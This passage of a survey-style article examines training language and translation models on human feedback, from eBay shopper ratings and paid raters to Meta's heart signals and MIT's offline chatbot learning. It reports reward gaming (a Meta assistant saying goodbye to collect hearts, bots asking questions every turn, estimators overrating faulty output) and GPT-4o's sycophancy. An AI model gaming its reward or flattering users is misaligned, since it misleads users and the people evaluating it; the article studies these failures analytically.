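Training on real ratings and on random ones gave the same BLEU score, slightly below the starting model's. To check whether the algorithm could learn from a log at all, the researchers ran it on 62,162 product titles with simulated ratings, calculated by comparing each translation with a reference. BLEU rose to 30.19 with the correct ratings, reached 31.11 with a reward estimator, and fell to 28.20 with randomly reassigned ratings. The algorithm could therefore learn from good feedback, and the shoppers'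 star ratings were the likely problem. However, the simulation had an advantage because its reward was nearly the same measure as the test.

The reward estimator also did poorly with the star ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the actual ratings of titles held out from training, compared with 0.88 for simulated ratings. Training minimized the squared error, which encourages predictions close to the average. That works poorly when most ratings are at the top of the scale and the rest are far below.

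Training against this estimator clearly led to metric gaming. The estimated user reward rose 1.49 points from 53.93, while TER worsened from 57.58 to 64.25, or almost seven more edits per 100 reference words. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the estimator greatly overrated translations with serious faults. BLEU hardly changed on average but varied considerably between the two runs.

Selecting titles by star rating made no clear difference either. Training on the five-star titles gave a BLEU score of 34.35 and training on a random sample of the same size gave 34.16, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was a weak test of whether high ratings identify good translations, because 55% of the titles in the random sample also had five stars. But training on all the titles, including the badly rated ones, gave the highest score of the three. The model apparently improved because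 it was imitating eBay's production system, which could already translate product titles.

### Search clicks and query words

The second log came from shoppers who searched in Spanish. eBay translated the query into English, found matching products, and showed their titles in Spanish. When a shopper clicked on a title, the site stored the query, its English translation, the original title and the translated title.

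To limit errors from the query translation and the search engine, Kreutzer and colleagues removed records in which the query was the same in both languages, or in which more than 90% of the words in the translated query were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

The reward came from the search query, and the click only determined which records entered the log. The theory was that shoppers' queries show which words they would use for a product. In one record, a shopper typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura", the usual word for the lock on a door. A better translation would have used the shopper's word, "candado".

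The paper defines a score called recall for how well a translated title $y$ matches the query $q$. The printed formula is

$$\text{recall}(y,q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{match}(y_t,q)$$

where $T$ is the number of words in the title and $\text{match}$ is 1 if a word occurs in the query and 0 otherwise. The translated title for the bicycle lock has 16 words, two of which are "bicicleta", so this gives 2/16, or 0.125. The paper reports 0.5 for the same title, which is the share of the two query words that the title contains. It also counts 61,965 titles with a recall of 1 and describes them as containing all the query words. Under the printed formula, those titles would have to consist only of query words. The researchers therefore almost certainly divided by the length of the query.

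For training, they gave each word its own reward instead of scoring the whole title. A word earned 1 if it appeared in the query or was spelled similarly to a query word, which allowed for plurals and typos. The rule accepted a difference of two letters, which made it loose for short words. For example, "gel" would have counted as a match for "red", the Spanish word for a net or network.

This reward can't be used alone, because it gives nothing for translating the rest of the title. The printed objective multiplies the rewards of all the words, so a single word outside the query makes the product zero. For the bicycle lock, "candado bicicleta" would get a reward, but "nuevo candado bicicleta" would get none, even though the seller described the lock as new. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that the model would learn to produce only query words. They prevented this by adding supervised training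 on the logged titles.

| Training | BLEU | TER | Query-word recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Supervised, all logged titles | 31.89 | 51.35 | – |
| Mixed loss, all logged titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Supervised with query-word reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

Recall rose by 22 points, although the figure in the paper's text is 12. About 17 of those points were available from the logged titles alone, and the query words added the other five. Those five points raised recall above the 65.33 of eBay's own logged translations, so the model learned something it could not have learned by imitating the production system.

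Using the query words raised BLEU by only 0.13 points over the mixed loss on all logged titles, which scored 34.39. Both methods scored about 2.5 points higher than supervised training alone. There was no control with randomly reassigned queries, so it's unclear how much of that gain depended on having the right query for each title.

The higher recall is also weak evidence of better translation, because the reward was designed to raise recall. The paper has no human ratings of the new translations, but it includes some examples. In the title of a listing for a surgical drill, the model trained on query words translated "drill" as "taladro" and "attachment" as "accesorio", both of which match a reference. The starting model had translated "attachment" as "adjuntos", a word for email attachments.

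In a title for make-up brushes, the new model correctly used "brochas", but translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution. For a set of shoe boxes, the shopper had typed "cajas plasticas para zapatos" (plastic boxes for shoes). The model's translation includes "para", but in the wrong place, so it begins "12 × for men", and it leaves out "women".

### Why companies seldom learn from their logs

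Two years later, *Learning from Human Feedback* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) described logs of user interactions as a gold mine that companies mostly used for one-off checks. A company might check its log for serious errors, or use it to decide whether to replace a system, and then never train on it.

Learning from users in real time was unattractive partly because testing and exploring on customers is difficult. Real-time learning can also slow down a system's responses, and some users give malicious feedback. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence mention Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to write offensive messages in 2016.

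Learning from a stored log avoids these risks, but the log lacks ratings of alternative translations. It also grows only as fast as people choose to react, so researchers can't generate more data when they need it. The feedback may also be too noisy to learn from, and the paper gives eBay's star ratings as an example.

Reinforcement learning had its most famous successes in games, which have none of these difficulties. Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* points out that a game's score is accurate and that a program can play as many rounds as needed.

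The 2020 paper suggests collecting feedback without interrupting people. The system could treat copying or sharing a translation unchanged as approval, and editing it as criticism. These signals are plentiful but can mislead, because people sometimes edit a correct translation to suit their own style. The paper also recommends training a reward estimator first and learning from its predictions, but acknowledges that nobody had measured how much bias this might introduce. The bias can be serious, as it was when the eBay estimator overrated faulty translations.

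### Thumbs and hearts in today's assistants

Chatbot companies later trained on their users' reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had limited the flattery. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no test removing only this reward, so although the reward probably contributed, it isn't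 known how much.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that learned flattery from thumbs ratings will pass a test based partly on those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

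In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since retired GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. This figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling user ratings differently.

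A study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues in *Science* helps explain why ratings might favour such answers. The 11 language models they tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred the sycophantic models, even though a single conversation with one made them less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. People also trusted the sycophantic answers more, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). The study didn't train a model on ratings, but it shows that users can like answers that are bad for them.

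Meta has published a more detailed experiment with a different signal, the heart that users can attach to its assistant's replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to whether people were still using the assistant a week or so later. Users put hearts on only about one message in 1,000.

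Meta's researchers trained a reward estimator on a million messages, adding examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. This is much higher than the 0.12 for eBay's estimator, but the two figures measure different things. eBay's estimator predicted the rating of a single title, while Meta averaged its predictions over 10,000 prompts, which removes much of the error.

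Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. All had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. They compared the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
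| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 more per million messages. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 7 to 187 more per million.

The model learned to raise its reward by saying goodbye, even when the user wasn't leaving. People often leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. When a user greeted it, one version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

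The estimator's 0.95 correlation did not reveal this because it came from models that had not been trained to collect hearts, and so had no particular tendency to exploit the link with goodbyes. BLEU had the same weakness when used as a training target.

Another group at Meta used user signals more cautiously. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They ended up using only the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and only to help select generated replies for supervised training. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators,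 and they write that how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning remains an open question.

Metric gaming persisted despite careful annotation. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning that the model has exploited the reward. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, which was the project's goal, but that doesn't show that the conversations were better for users.

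Even honest ratings can be misleading if the people who leave them aren't typical. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers 80% of the time. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, then 1,000 answers produce 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so only 29% of the ratings are positive.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public dataset of chatbot answers. The plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true quality, depending on the strength of the bias. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when it included rough prior knowledge of how often people leave each kind of rating. Without that knowledge, the methods they tested were off by 22 to 33 points. In the example above, 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down fit equally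 well with a 29% success rate if all users respond equally often and with an 80% success rate if dissatisfied users respond more often.

At eBay, the bias may have been in the opposite direction, since most titles had high ratings. Reweighting the responses could correct an average, but if a shopper was rating the product, the star rating still would not measure the quality of the translation.

Written feedback can be more useful because users can explain what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised their answers with and without the user's comments. The revisions that used the comments fixed the problem significantly more often. But when a fix depended on the user's comment, language model judges frequently preferred the answer that still had the problem. Researchers who rely on such judges could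 therefore conclude that user feedback is useless when it had helped.

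## Paid raters: scores, comparisons and error marks for translations (2018 to 2020)

eBay's shoppers rated translations without instructions, and the system learned nothing useful from their stars. Heidelberg University then tried more controlled conditions. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of asking university students for their opinion. One group of 16 students scored single translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another group of 14 saw two translations of the same sentence and either chose the better one or said they had no preference.

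Two models translated TED talk sentences from German into English, one a general model and the other further trained on TED talks. The researchers picked 400 pairs of translations, giving 800 translations to score. The translations in each pair were similar in length but differed a lot in how closely they matched the reference translation, which the students never saw. The students judged a quarter of the pairs twice, to test whether their judgements stayed the same.

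### Generous and strict raters

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same translation, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole collection. For five-point scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

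Suppose one rater gives three translations 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. They agree completely about which translations are better and by how much, but their scores always differ by 2, so $D_o$ is 4. Two scores picked at random from the six also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha is 0. Subtracting each rater's own average, here 4 and 2, turns both sets of scores into 1, 0 and −1 and raises alpha to 1. Full standardization also divides by each rater's standard deviation, which corrects for raters who use more or less of the scale.

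| Type of judgement | Agreement between raters | Raters' agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| – standardized | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| – standardized, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| – standardized, without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| – 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| – without the most disputed pairs | 0.35 | 0.57 |

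Scores and comparisons were about equally reliable until standardization raised the agreement on scores. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, because a strict rater and a generous one can already agree on which translation is better. Their disagreements come from something else, such as how much they care about style.

Students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves, but with so few raters this could be chance. Julia Kreutzer's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), checks this more directly by turning the scores into comparisons, counting the higher-scored translation of each pair as the winner. Agreement between raters was then 0.26, slightly higher than for real comparisons, but raters' agreement with themselves was only 0.28.

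Comparisons were hardest when the two translations were nearly the same. For a sentence about a pension plan, the students split almost evenly between "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" and "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds". But they all preferred "I gave my usual talk" to "I thought my usual talk". Scores varied most when a translation left something out. For example, "Find out how you would survive" translates the first of two German sentences well but omits the second. Students scoring it had to decide how much the omission mattered, whereas comparing it with a complete translation would have been easy.

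Kreutzer and colleagues also tried removing unreliable raters. They kept the 8 scorers whose self-agreement (alpha) was at least 0.49 and the 5 comparers who reached 0.66. Agreement between raters rose in both groups, but much more for scores. Removing the items raters disagreed on most, while keeping at least 70% of all items, helped comparisons more. These gains may be smaller with new raters, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same data. The rater filter also can't detect a consistent bias, so someone who always favours the longer translation would pass.

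### A reward estimator from 800 translations

Eight hundred translations are very few for training a translation system, so the researchers used them to train reward estimators. They trained one to predict the average standardized score and the other on comparisons, using the preference formula that Böhm and colleagues later used for summaries.

To keep the estimators from memorizing so few examples, the researchers added 90,000 translations of other texts, scored with BLEU instead of by people. These extra examples made up about 80% of the training batches.

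After supervised training on 5.9 million general sentence pairs, the translation system scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Reinforcement learning then sampled five translations of each sentence and used the estimator's predictions as rewards. The researchers made the sampling less random than usual to keep the translations similar to those the estimator had seen.

The table also shows the estimators' rank correlation with TER, the edit count, on 1,314 new translations. A good estimator should have a strongly negative correlation because a high TER means a poor match.

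| Estimator trained on | Correlation with TER | BLEU of the translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | −0.22 | 28.1 |
| Human scores, consistent raters only | −0.23 | 28.1 |
| Human comparisons | −0.13 | 27.8 |
| Simulated scores | −0.26 | 28.2 |
| Simulated comparisons | −0.13 | 27.8 |

Human scores raised BLEU by 1.1 points and human comparisons by 0.8. Keeping only the consistent raters made no difference to the translations, though it nearly doubled the agreement between raters. For comparison, unlimited rewards calculated from the references raised BLEU to 32.5, and supervised training on the references raised it to 34.3.

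The published statistics imply that every student judged all 800 translations. With repeats, that comes to about 16,000 scores, or 20 for each translation.

### Did the system learn human preferences?

The rise in BLEU is weak evidence that it did. The estimator learned mostly from BLEU scores, and Kreutzer writes that the extra data helped keep it aligned with BLEU, which was also the metric used in the test. An estimator trained on the extra data alone might have produced much of the same gain, but the study didn't include one. The study also lacked a shuffled-ratings control like the one that exposed the problem at eBay, and nobody rated the final translations.

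The researchers also tried learning directly from the 800 scored translations, without an estimator or the extra data. This raised BLEU to 27.5, whether the scores came from students or from BLEU. But half of the translations came from the model that had already learned from TED references, so the system may have improved by imitating that model, much as eBay's improved by imitating the production system.

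The sharpening effect that Choshen and colleagues described probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because TED talks were new to this system, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer later found that a constant reward hardly helps on a new kind of text. The estimator's predictions must have contained some useful information, but it's unclear how much of it came from the students.

The advantage of scores over comparisons also can't be put down to more reliable raters, because it was just as large in the simulations, which had no raters. A likelier cause is how the researchers simulated comparisons. For two translations with BLEU scores $b_1$ and $b_2$, the estimator had to predict that the first would win with probability

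$$\frac{e^{b_1}}{e^{b_1}+e^{b_2}}$$

BLEU runs from 0 to 1 here, so a translation with a score of 0.5 beats one with 0.2 only 57% of the time, and a score of 1 beats a score of 0 only 73% of the time. The extra 90,000 examples probably used the same formula. If so, the comparison estimator was trained on data in which most differences in quality had little effect on which translation won. The experiment therefore shows only that this way of learning from comparisons worked less well, not that people should give scores.

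### Why language model developers chose comparisons

Developers of language models mostly used comparisons instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They found that comparisons were easier for people than absolute scores in some tasks, and equally useful for learning. OpenAI then used comparisons for its summarizers too. In *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues add that reducing a complex text to one number is a poorly defined task, and that scores may not distinguish outputs of similar quality.

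A comparison, however, doesn't show whether both texts are good or bad, or how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this missing information can make it impossible to identify the best model. Suppose model A gives a safer answer to a medical question and model B gives a slightly more elegant answer to another question, so each wins one comparison. The data would be the same whether the developer cared more about safety or about elegance, so no algorithm could choose the better model in both cases.

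Their solution was to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, which took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. They collected 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on the amounts favoured the better answer about as often as one trained on plain comparisons (51.6% against 51.1%). When each case was weighted by what people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the model trained on the amounts did better where more was at stake. These results don't support using star ratings, because the step from one star to two may not be worth the same as the step from four to five.

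Recent evidence on reliability is mixed. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two. The alphas for which translation was better were:

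| Task | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, marking errors | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Side by side, choosing the better | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Side by side, marking errors | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing the better of two translations was hardly more reliable than judging each one separately, much as in 2018, though it cost about a third less than marking errors. The systems in each pair were of similar quality, which made choosing between them difficult. The clearest improvement came from having raters mark errors with both translations side by side. When the same error occurred in two Chinese–English translations, raters marked it in both 67% of the time if they saw the translations together and 27% of the time if they saw them separately.

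In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), the same experts compared and rated 150 Chinese paintings. They agreed more on the comparisons (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on the ratings (0.70), but the researchers still needed the ratings to put the results on a common scale. Paintings are also much quicker to compare than long texts.

People don't always agree with their own earlier comparisons, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called an answer "slightly better", they preferred it again 59% of the time.

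Results with automatic judges also conflict. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that comparisons contained 4.5 times less noise than absolute scores, but that figure comes from pairs with the smallest difference in quality. For pairs with the largest difference, the estimated noise was more than three times as high, and the judge chose correctly only 56% of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features of an answer misled language model judges more often when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately.

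The choice between ratings and comparisons seems to matter less as reward models get stronger. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used two datasets in which people had rated and compared the same answers. Reward models trained on ratings did much better overall, as in 2018, but the gap was much smaller for the stronger models. With a larger model, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found almost no difference on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. Training on ratings gave a score of 93.0 and training on comparisons gave 92.7, as long as the comparisons recorded how strongly people preferred the winner. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7.

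### Marking the wrong words

Scores and comparisons don't identify the wrong words in a translation, so the system has to infer them. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked people to click on the wrong words instead. Ten students, most of them studying translation or interpreting, worked on English–German translations of TED talks. Each marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected 100 others, and chose between the two methods for another 100.

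Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, a difference of 42 seconds, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. Corrections also needed about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. The paper's conclusion that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort overstates these results.

Raters agreed less about marks than about corrections, with an alpha of 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections on the share of words in a sentence that needed changing. But the students who corrected sentences often changed things that were already right. They left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, while those who marked errors left 26% unmarked. Marks also can't show that a word is missing or that the words are in the wrong order.

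For training, each word $\hat y_t$ of the system's translation gets its own weight $\delta_t$, and the system maximizes

$$\sum_{t}\delta_t\,\log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1},\,x)$$

The best weights were −0.5 for marked words and +0.5 for the rest. In "the committee will not meet again on friday morning", a reader would mark "not". Training would then make that word less likely and the other eight more likely. A single score for the sentence would make all nine more likely or all nine less likely.

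The feedback covered just over 1,000 sentences for each method. These were the results on 1,043 other sentences from the talks:

| Feedback | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Corrections, a fifth of the sentences | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Marks | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Marks, wrong words ignored instead of penalized | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Marks turned into one score per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 |
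| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 |

Error marks worked as well as corrections on BLEU and TER and took far less time to collect. A fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the marks but gave a much smaller gain. Random marks raised BLEU by 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for human marks, so most of the gain from human marks depended on where people clicked or how often.

The number of errors seems to have mattered more than their location. When the researchers reduced each sentence's marks to a single score, BLEU fell by only 0.1 points. Knowing where the errors were therefore added little in this experiment, even though it should have solved the problem of giving every word the same credit. The benefit might be larger with more data, but the system still couldn't learn from a mark which word to use instead.

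Three bilingual raters also compared a sample of 120 translations from each newly trained model with the starting model's. They preferred the model trained on marks in 43% of cases and the starting model in 36%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. They preferred the model trained on corrections in 49% of cases and the starting model in 35%.

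## MIT's chatbots: learning offline from users' reactions (2019 to 2020)

A message in a conversation has many acceptable replies, so comparing a chatbot's reply with one reference is of little use. In 2016, Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and colleagues instead wrote rewards for chatbots by hand. These rewards measured qualities of the bot's own text, such as how easy a reply was to answer, rather than people's reactions to it.

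*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) based most of its reward on what users typed next. The MIT researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and logged 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on the log alone, partly because people had taught Microsoft's Tay to be offensive when it learned from them live. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used 46,061 exchanges, or 45,179 after the researchers removed profanity and invalid messages.

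### Turning reactions into a number

The 2019 reward had seven parts, each with a weight of between 12% and 16%. One part was a sentiment score for the user's message, which the researchers calculated from the predictions of DeepMoji, a program that predicted which of 64 emojis would suit the message. Other parts counted the user's words, the length of the conversation and each "ha". The reward also included a bonus if the user's mood improved, and it favoured replies close in meaning to the user's message. A reply earned half a point for a question word and half for a question mark, because psychologists regard asking questions as a listening skill.

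In both studies, users could also vote a reply up or down. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues calculated 30 possible rewards for the logged replies and kept eight that matched these votes. They left out conversation length, which had been part of the 2019 reward, because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

Only two of the eight rewards, those for the user's sentiment and laughter, measured reactions to the bot's reply. They made up 20% of the combined reward, compared with about 70% for user reactions in 2019. The other six measured the bot's own text or how closely it matched what the user had said, so the bot could earn them even if the user disliked the reply.

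### Why Q-learning overrates unfamiliar replies

REINFORCE learns from texts that the policy has just written, but this log contained the replies of other bots. Q-learning can in principle learn from any system's output. It trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward for writing word $a$ after the text $s$, which includes the conversation and the unfinished reply. The bot then tends to choose words with high values. The critic in Montréal's actor-critic method estimated similar values, but it could also use a reference text.

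For each word in the log, training moves the estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that point and $Q_T$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.5, so a reward loses half its value with each word that separates it from the present. If the user's reaction counts only at the end of a ten-word reply, as the formula suggests, it adds just 0.2% of its size to the value of the first word.

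The larger problem is that training uses the highest value estimated for any possible next word. The bots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and the log doesn't show what would happen after most of them. Suppose that every next word is really worth 0.5, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20,000 estimates will then be about 0.9. Training uses this overestimate as if it were correct, which also raises the estimates for the words before it.

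A bot that learns live would use a word it had overrated, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate. An offline learner gets no reactions to its own replies, so its overestimates go uncorrected. It can end up preferring replies because the log contains nothing like them.

To make the estimates more cautious, Jaques and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They ran $Q_T$ five times with different parts switched off and kept the lowest value for each word. If an unfamiliar word gets values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, its estimate is 0.2. A familiar word with values between 0.49 and 0.52 gets an estimate of 0.49, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. In practice, this made little difference to human ratings. Adding it to plain Q-learning changed the total rating from 11.91 to 11.07 in 2019 and from 8.70 to 9.38 in 2020, and both changes were within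 the margin of error.

### The KL penalty, word by word

The KL penalty made a much bigger difference. It imposes a cost on the bot for moving away from the language model it started from. Unlike Salesforce's supervised term, it needs no references, only a frozen copy of the original model. With $\pi$ for the policy in training, $p$ for the original model and $y$ for a reply, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(y)}{c}\right] - \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log p(y)\big]$$

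and a larger $c$ gives the penalty more weight. Since the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its words, the objective can be written word by word:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\frac{r_t}{c} + \log p(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

Each word therefore has its own penalty, $\log(\pi/p)$. The penalty is zero if the two models give the word the same probability, and 0.69 if the policy makes it twice as likely. Subtracting the penalty from the reward adds $\log p$, which favours realistic words, and $-\log\pi$, which discourages the policy from always choosing the same word.

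Suppose a bot has three possible first words and $c$ is 2, as in both MIT studies:

| First word | Original probability | Reward | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hey | 70% | 0 | 47% |
| i'm | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| where | 5% | 4 | 25% |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always write "where". With it, the best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/c}$ and divides by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r/c + \log p = \log\pi^* + \log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

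$$J(\pi) = \log Z - \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $J$ is highest at $\pi^*$. In the example, its highest value is 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the original model and $4/2 - \log 20 = -1.00$ for a bot that always writes "where". With $c = 8$, the best policy would write "where" only 8% of the time.

Jaques and colleagues also tried a version of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with a soft one:

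$$\Psi(s_t,a_t) = \frac{r_t}{c} + \log p(a_t\mid s_t) + \gamma\log\sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s_{t+1},a')}$$

Because $\Psi$ includes $\log p$, each possible next word counts in proportion to its original probability, so overestimating the value of a word with a one-in-a-million probability does little damage.

### From melodies to language models

KL penalties were already common in control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied one to a network that wrote melodies. The network had learned from 30,000 songs, but 63% of its notes belonged to excessive repetitions. Rewards based on rules of composition reduced that share to nearly zero. In a test with 192 ratings, listeners liked all three penalized versions significantly better than the original.

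The penalty kept the melodies close to real songs. A version trained without it chose notes that the original network gave an average probability of about 2.6%, no better than picking at random from the 38 options.

The same researchers also trained a network to write chemical formulas for possible drugs. The network learned to score well by repeating "N" or making long chains of carbon atoms, so the researchers added rules against both. Its molecules were still too simple, and their average score for resembling a drug fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The KL penalty discourages unusual outputs, so it does little against ways of gaming a reward that produce ordinary-looking ones. Carbon, for example, was already very common in the original network's output.

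At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues cited both the melody study and the 2019 chatbot study when they added a KL penalty to their language models. They trained with PPO instead of Q-learning and subtracted the penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Dividing this by $\beta$ gives the MIT objective with $c = \beta$. For news summaries $\beta$ was 0.1, and the researchers scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1. If one summary scores a standard deviation higher than another, the best policy multiplies its probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much as the other's. The restraint is stronger than this factor suggests, because spread over a summary of 75 words or word fragments it comes to only 14% for each.

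When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a happy or descriptive style, raters judged only the style, so the researchers also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near 10 for the happy style and 6 for the descriptive one.

They also compared two rewards for happy text, one learned from 5,000 human comparisons and the other an automatic sentiment score trained on Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human comparisons for 77% of the story openings. This is some evidence against trusting automatic sentiment scores like those in the MIT studies, although product reviews are very different from stories.

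### Questions in every turn, then cheerfulness

Without the KL penalty, the 2019 bot exploited its reward by asking a question in every turn and making its replies the maximum length of 30 words and punctuation marks. It largely ignored what the user had written and produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?" and "you are so good for you".

The bot could earn the reward for asking questions without any help from the user, which explains the questions. But nothing in the 2019 reward favored long replies. Overestimated values are a likely cause, because they would make writing one more word always seem better than stopping.

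Bots trained with the penalty wrote more realistic sentences and became polite, supportive and cheerful. Jaques and colleagues noticed the change while chatting with them and then confirmed it by counting phrases such as "have a great day" and "you're not alone". A bot trained only to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful. Another, trained to make users write more, became very polite but was not the best at getting longer answers. The researchers suspected that the log was too small for the bot to learn how to get them.

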